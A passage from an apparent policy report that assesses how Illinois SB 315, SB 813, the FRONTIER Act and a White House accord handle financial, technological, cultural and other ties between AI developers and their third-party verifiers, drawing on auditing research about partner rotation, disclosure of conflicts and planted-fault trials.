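| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Required | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| White House accord | Voluntary; deadline 31 December 2026 | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

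Some of these marks are debatable. SB 813 gets "partly" for organisational ties because the agency has to consider the bill's criteria but may not have to insist on them. The FRONTIER Act gets "required" although its central phrase is undefined. Future regulations could also add to the Act's marks in any column.

No law or standard in the table is rated "required" for financial ties, because they all allow the company being examined, or its board, to choose and pay the verifier. The American AI laws forbid making the verifier's pay depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourably. But they still let a developer switch to a more lenient verifier the next year, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits.

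The gaps in the technological column are surprising, because a regulator could easily check for these ties, for example by asking which AI model each side uses. The texts deal mainly with verifiers who helped to build the system, and none of the American ones covers whether the verifier uses the developer's simulator, test data or model. IEEE's standard has long called for verifiers to use their own tools. Lawmakers therefore leave out even some ties that are easy to see, apparently because they borrowed from financial auditing, where shared software is a smaller worry.

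No law or standard in the table deals with educational ties. The rotation of audit partners under Sarbanes-Oxley and California's 12-month gap for former employees address cultural ties indirectly. Ethical ties are covered better, mostly because a personal relationship can count as a conflict of interest. A verifier whose only tie to the developer is a shared view of acceptable risk would satisfy every law and standard in the table.

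### How a rule can reach a tie

A prohibition works when officials can describe a tie exactly, such as a shareholding or an employment contract, and find it in a record. Recusal is narrower, because it removes one person from one assignment. A surveyor inspecting a ferry can step aside if his sister works for its maker, and a colleague can do the survey. This avoids disqualifying the whole firm, but the colleague may still care about the sister's job, and in a small field there may be no colleague with the right skills.

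Disclosure leaves the tie in place and lets readers decide how much it matters. Rotation also allows ties to form, but limits how long they have to grow. Both suit friendship and familiarity better than a ban does, because there is no clear point at which a good working relationship becomes too close.

A rule can also require a mix of verifiers with different ties. A port could hire one surveyor who knows the maker's software from the inside and another who has never worked in the industry but paddles every weekend. Both have ties, but they are unlikely to overlook the same things. Under SB 813, the agency's working groups, which advise on the bill's criteria, must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the bill doesn't require a similar mix in the teams that do the assessing. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a further assessment to reproduce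 a verifier's findings, but it doesn't require a different verifier to carry out that assessment.

### Does rotation work?

Rotating auditors does not replace other safeguards. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could work for a plant for no more than three years, but they still filed false reports, and each new auditor still depended on the plant for the fee.

Better evidence comes from audits of Chinese companies, where the partners who sign must step down after a fixed period. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to correct errors, so rotation may help even before the successor takes over.

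Replacing the whole audit firm can backfire. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, with no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may not know the business well enough to recognise a false figure. But companies with something to hide may be more likely to change auditors, which would produce the same pattern.

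Italy is a better test of this because its listed companies have to change audit firms. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that newly appointed firms charged less at first and spent more hours on the work, but the quality of reported earnings was still lower in the first three years than later.

Together, these studies support changing the person in charge more often than the firm. For AI, an evaluation organisation would keep its records of a laboratory while a new lead evaluator took over every few years. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act sets how often the lead evaluator must change. Rotation does little about a culture that the whole profession shares, because a new evaluator from the same background will overlook the same things.

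### When disclosure backfires

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from people who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. Estimators who were told about the incentive allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and did worse than those who weren't told. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or may have expected the estimators to discount their advice.

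People may also follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure reduced trust in an adviser but increased the pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) report in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to turn it down so they would have none to disclose. A disclosure rule may therefore help mostly by leading advisers to avoid conflicts.

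These experiments bear on the new laws, although they were short and dealt with personal advice, and a regulator reading an audit report is better placed to resist biased advice than a student guessing at coins. In Illinois, the public learns of an auditor's conflicts from the finished report, when it is too late to choose another auditor. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers report their funding to the official who licenses them, which is more useful because that official can respond by revoking the licence.

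### Should the less visible ties be left to professional judgement?

A rule that nobody can check may do harm, because a certificate stating that a surveyor is free of cultural ties would create confidence without evidence. Rules based on stand-ins such as a shared university are easy to check but crude, because they would exclude people who have never met and miss close friends who studied at different universities. AI evaluation has few experts to spare, and social ties may not always do harm. In South Korea, social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better accounts in one respect. If officials could reject evaluators for their outlook, a developer could also try to have its sharpest critics removed as ideologues. It may be better to leave such cases to professionals who know their colleagues and the work than to settle them by statute.

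But these ties distort professional judgement, as with the surveyor who recorded a four-metre pass as normal. Leaving the matter to the profession therefore works only if some of its members would disagree. Some of the less visible ties also leave records, such as the university records used in the Chinese studies and the employment histories California will rely on. A register of where evaluators trained and worked would let others look for patterns without excluding anyone.

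Much of the disagreement disappears if rules apply to the work instead of the person. Without establishing why surveyors forget canoes, a port authority can require that people from outside the trade add tests to the plan, or it can send surveyors a ferry with a planted fault and see whether they find it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, planted-fault trials should be part of evaluators' routine work, without the evaluators knowing which cases are tests. An evaluator with a blind spot would fail whether the cause was training, habit or loyalty. However, whoever plants the faults may share the blind spot, and the trials would not reveal disagreements about how serious a known fault is.

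This evidence suggests that prohibitions suit ties through shares, jobs and side services, while performance tests and mixed teams suit ties through culture and education. Loyalty falls between the two because family links are easy to record but friendships are not. None of the American texts requires tests with planted faults or teams with different backgrounds, though regulators could add both under SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on anything that threatens verifiers' independence from the industry. Those reports could include a count of evaluators who used to work for the companies they evaluate, which is currently missing.
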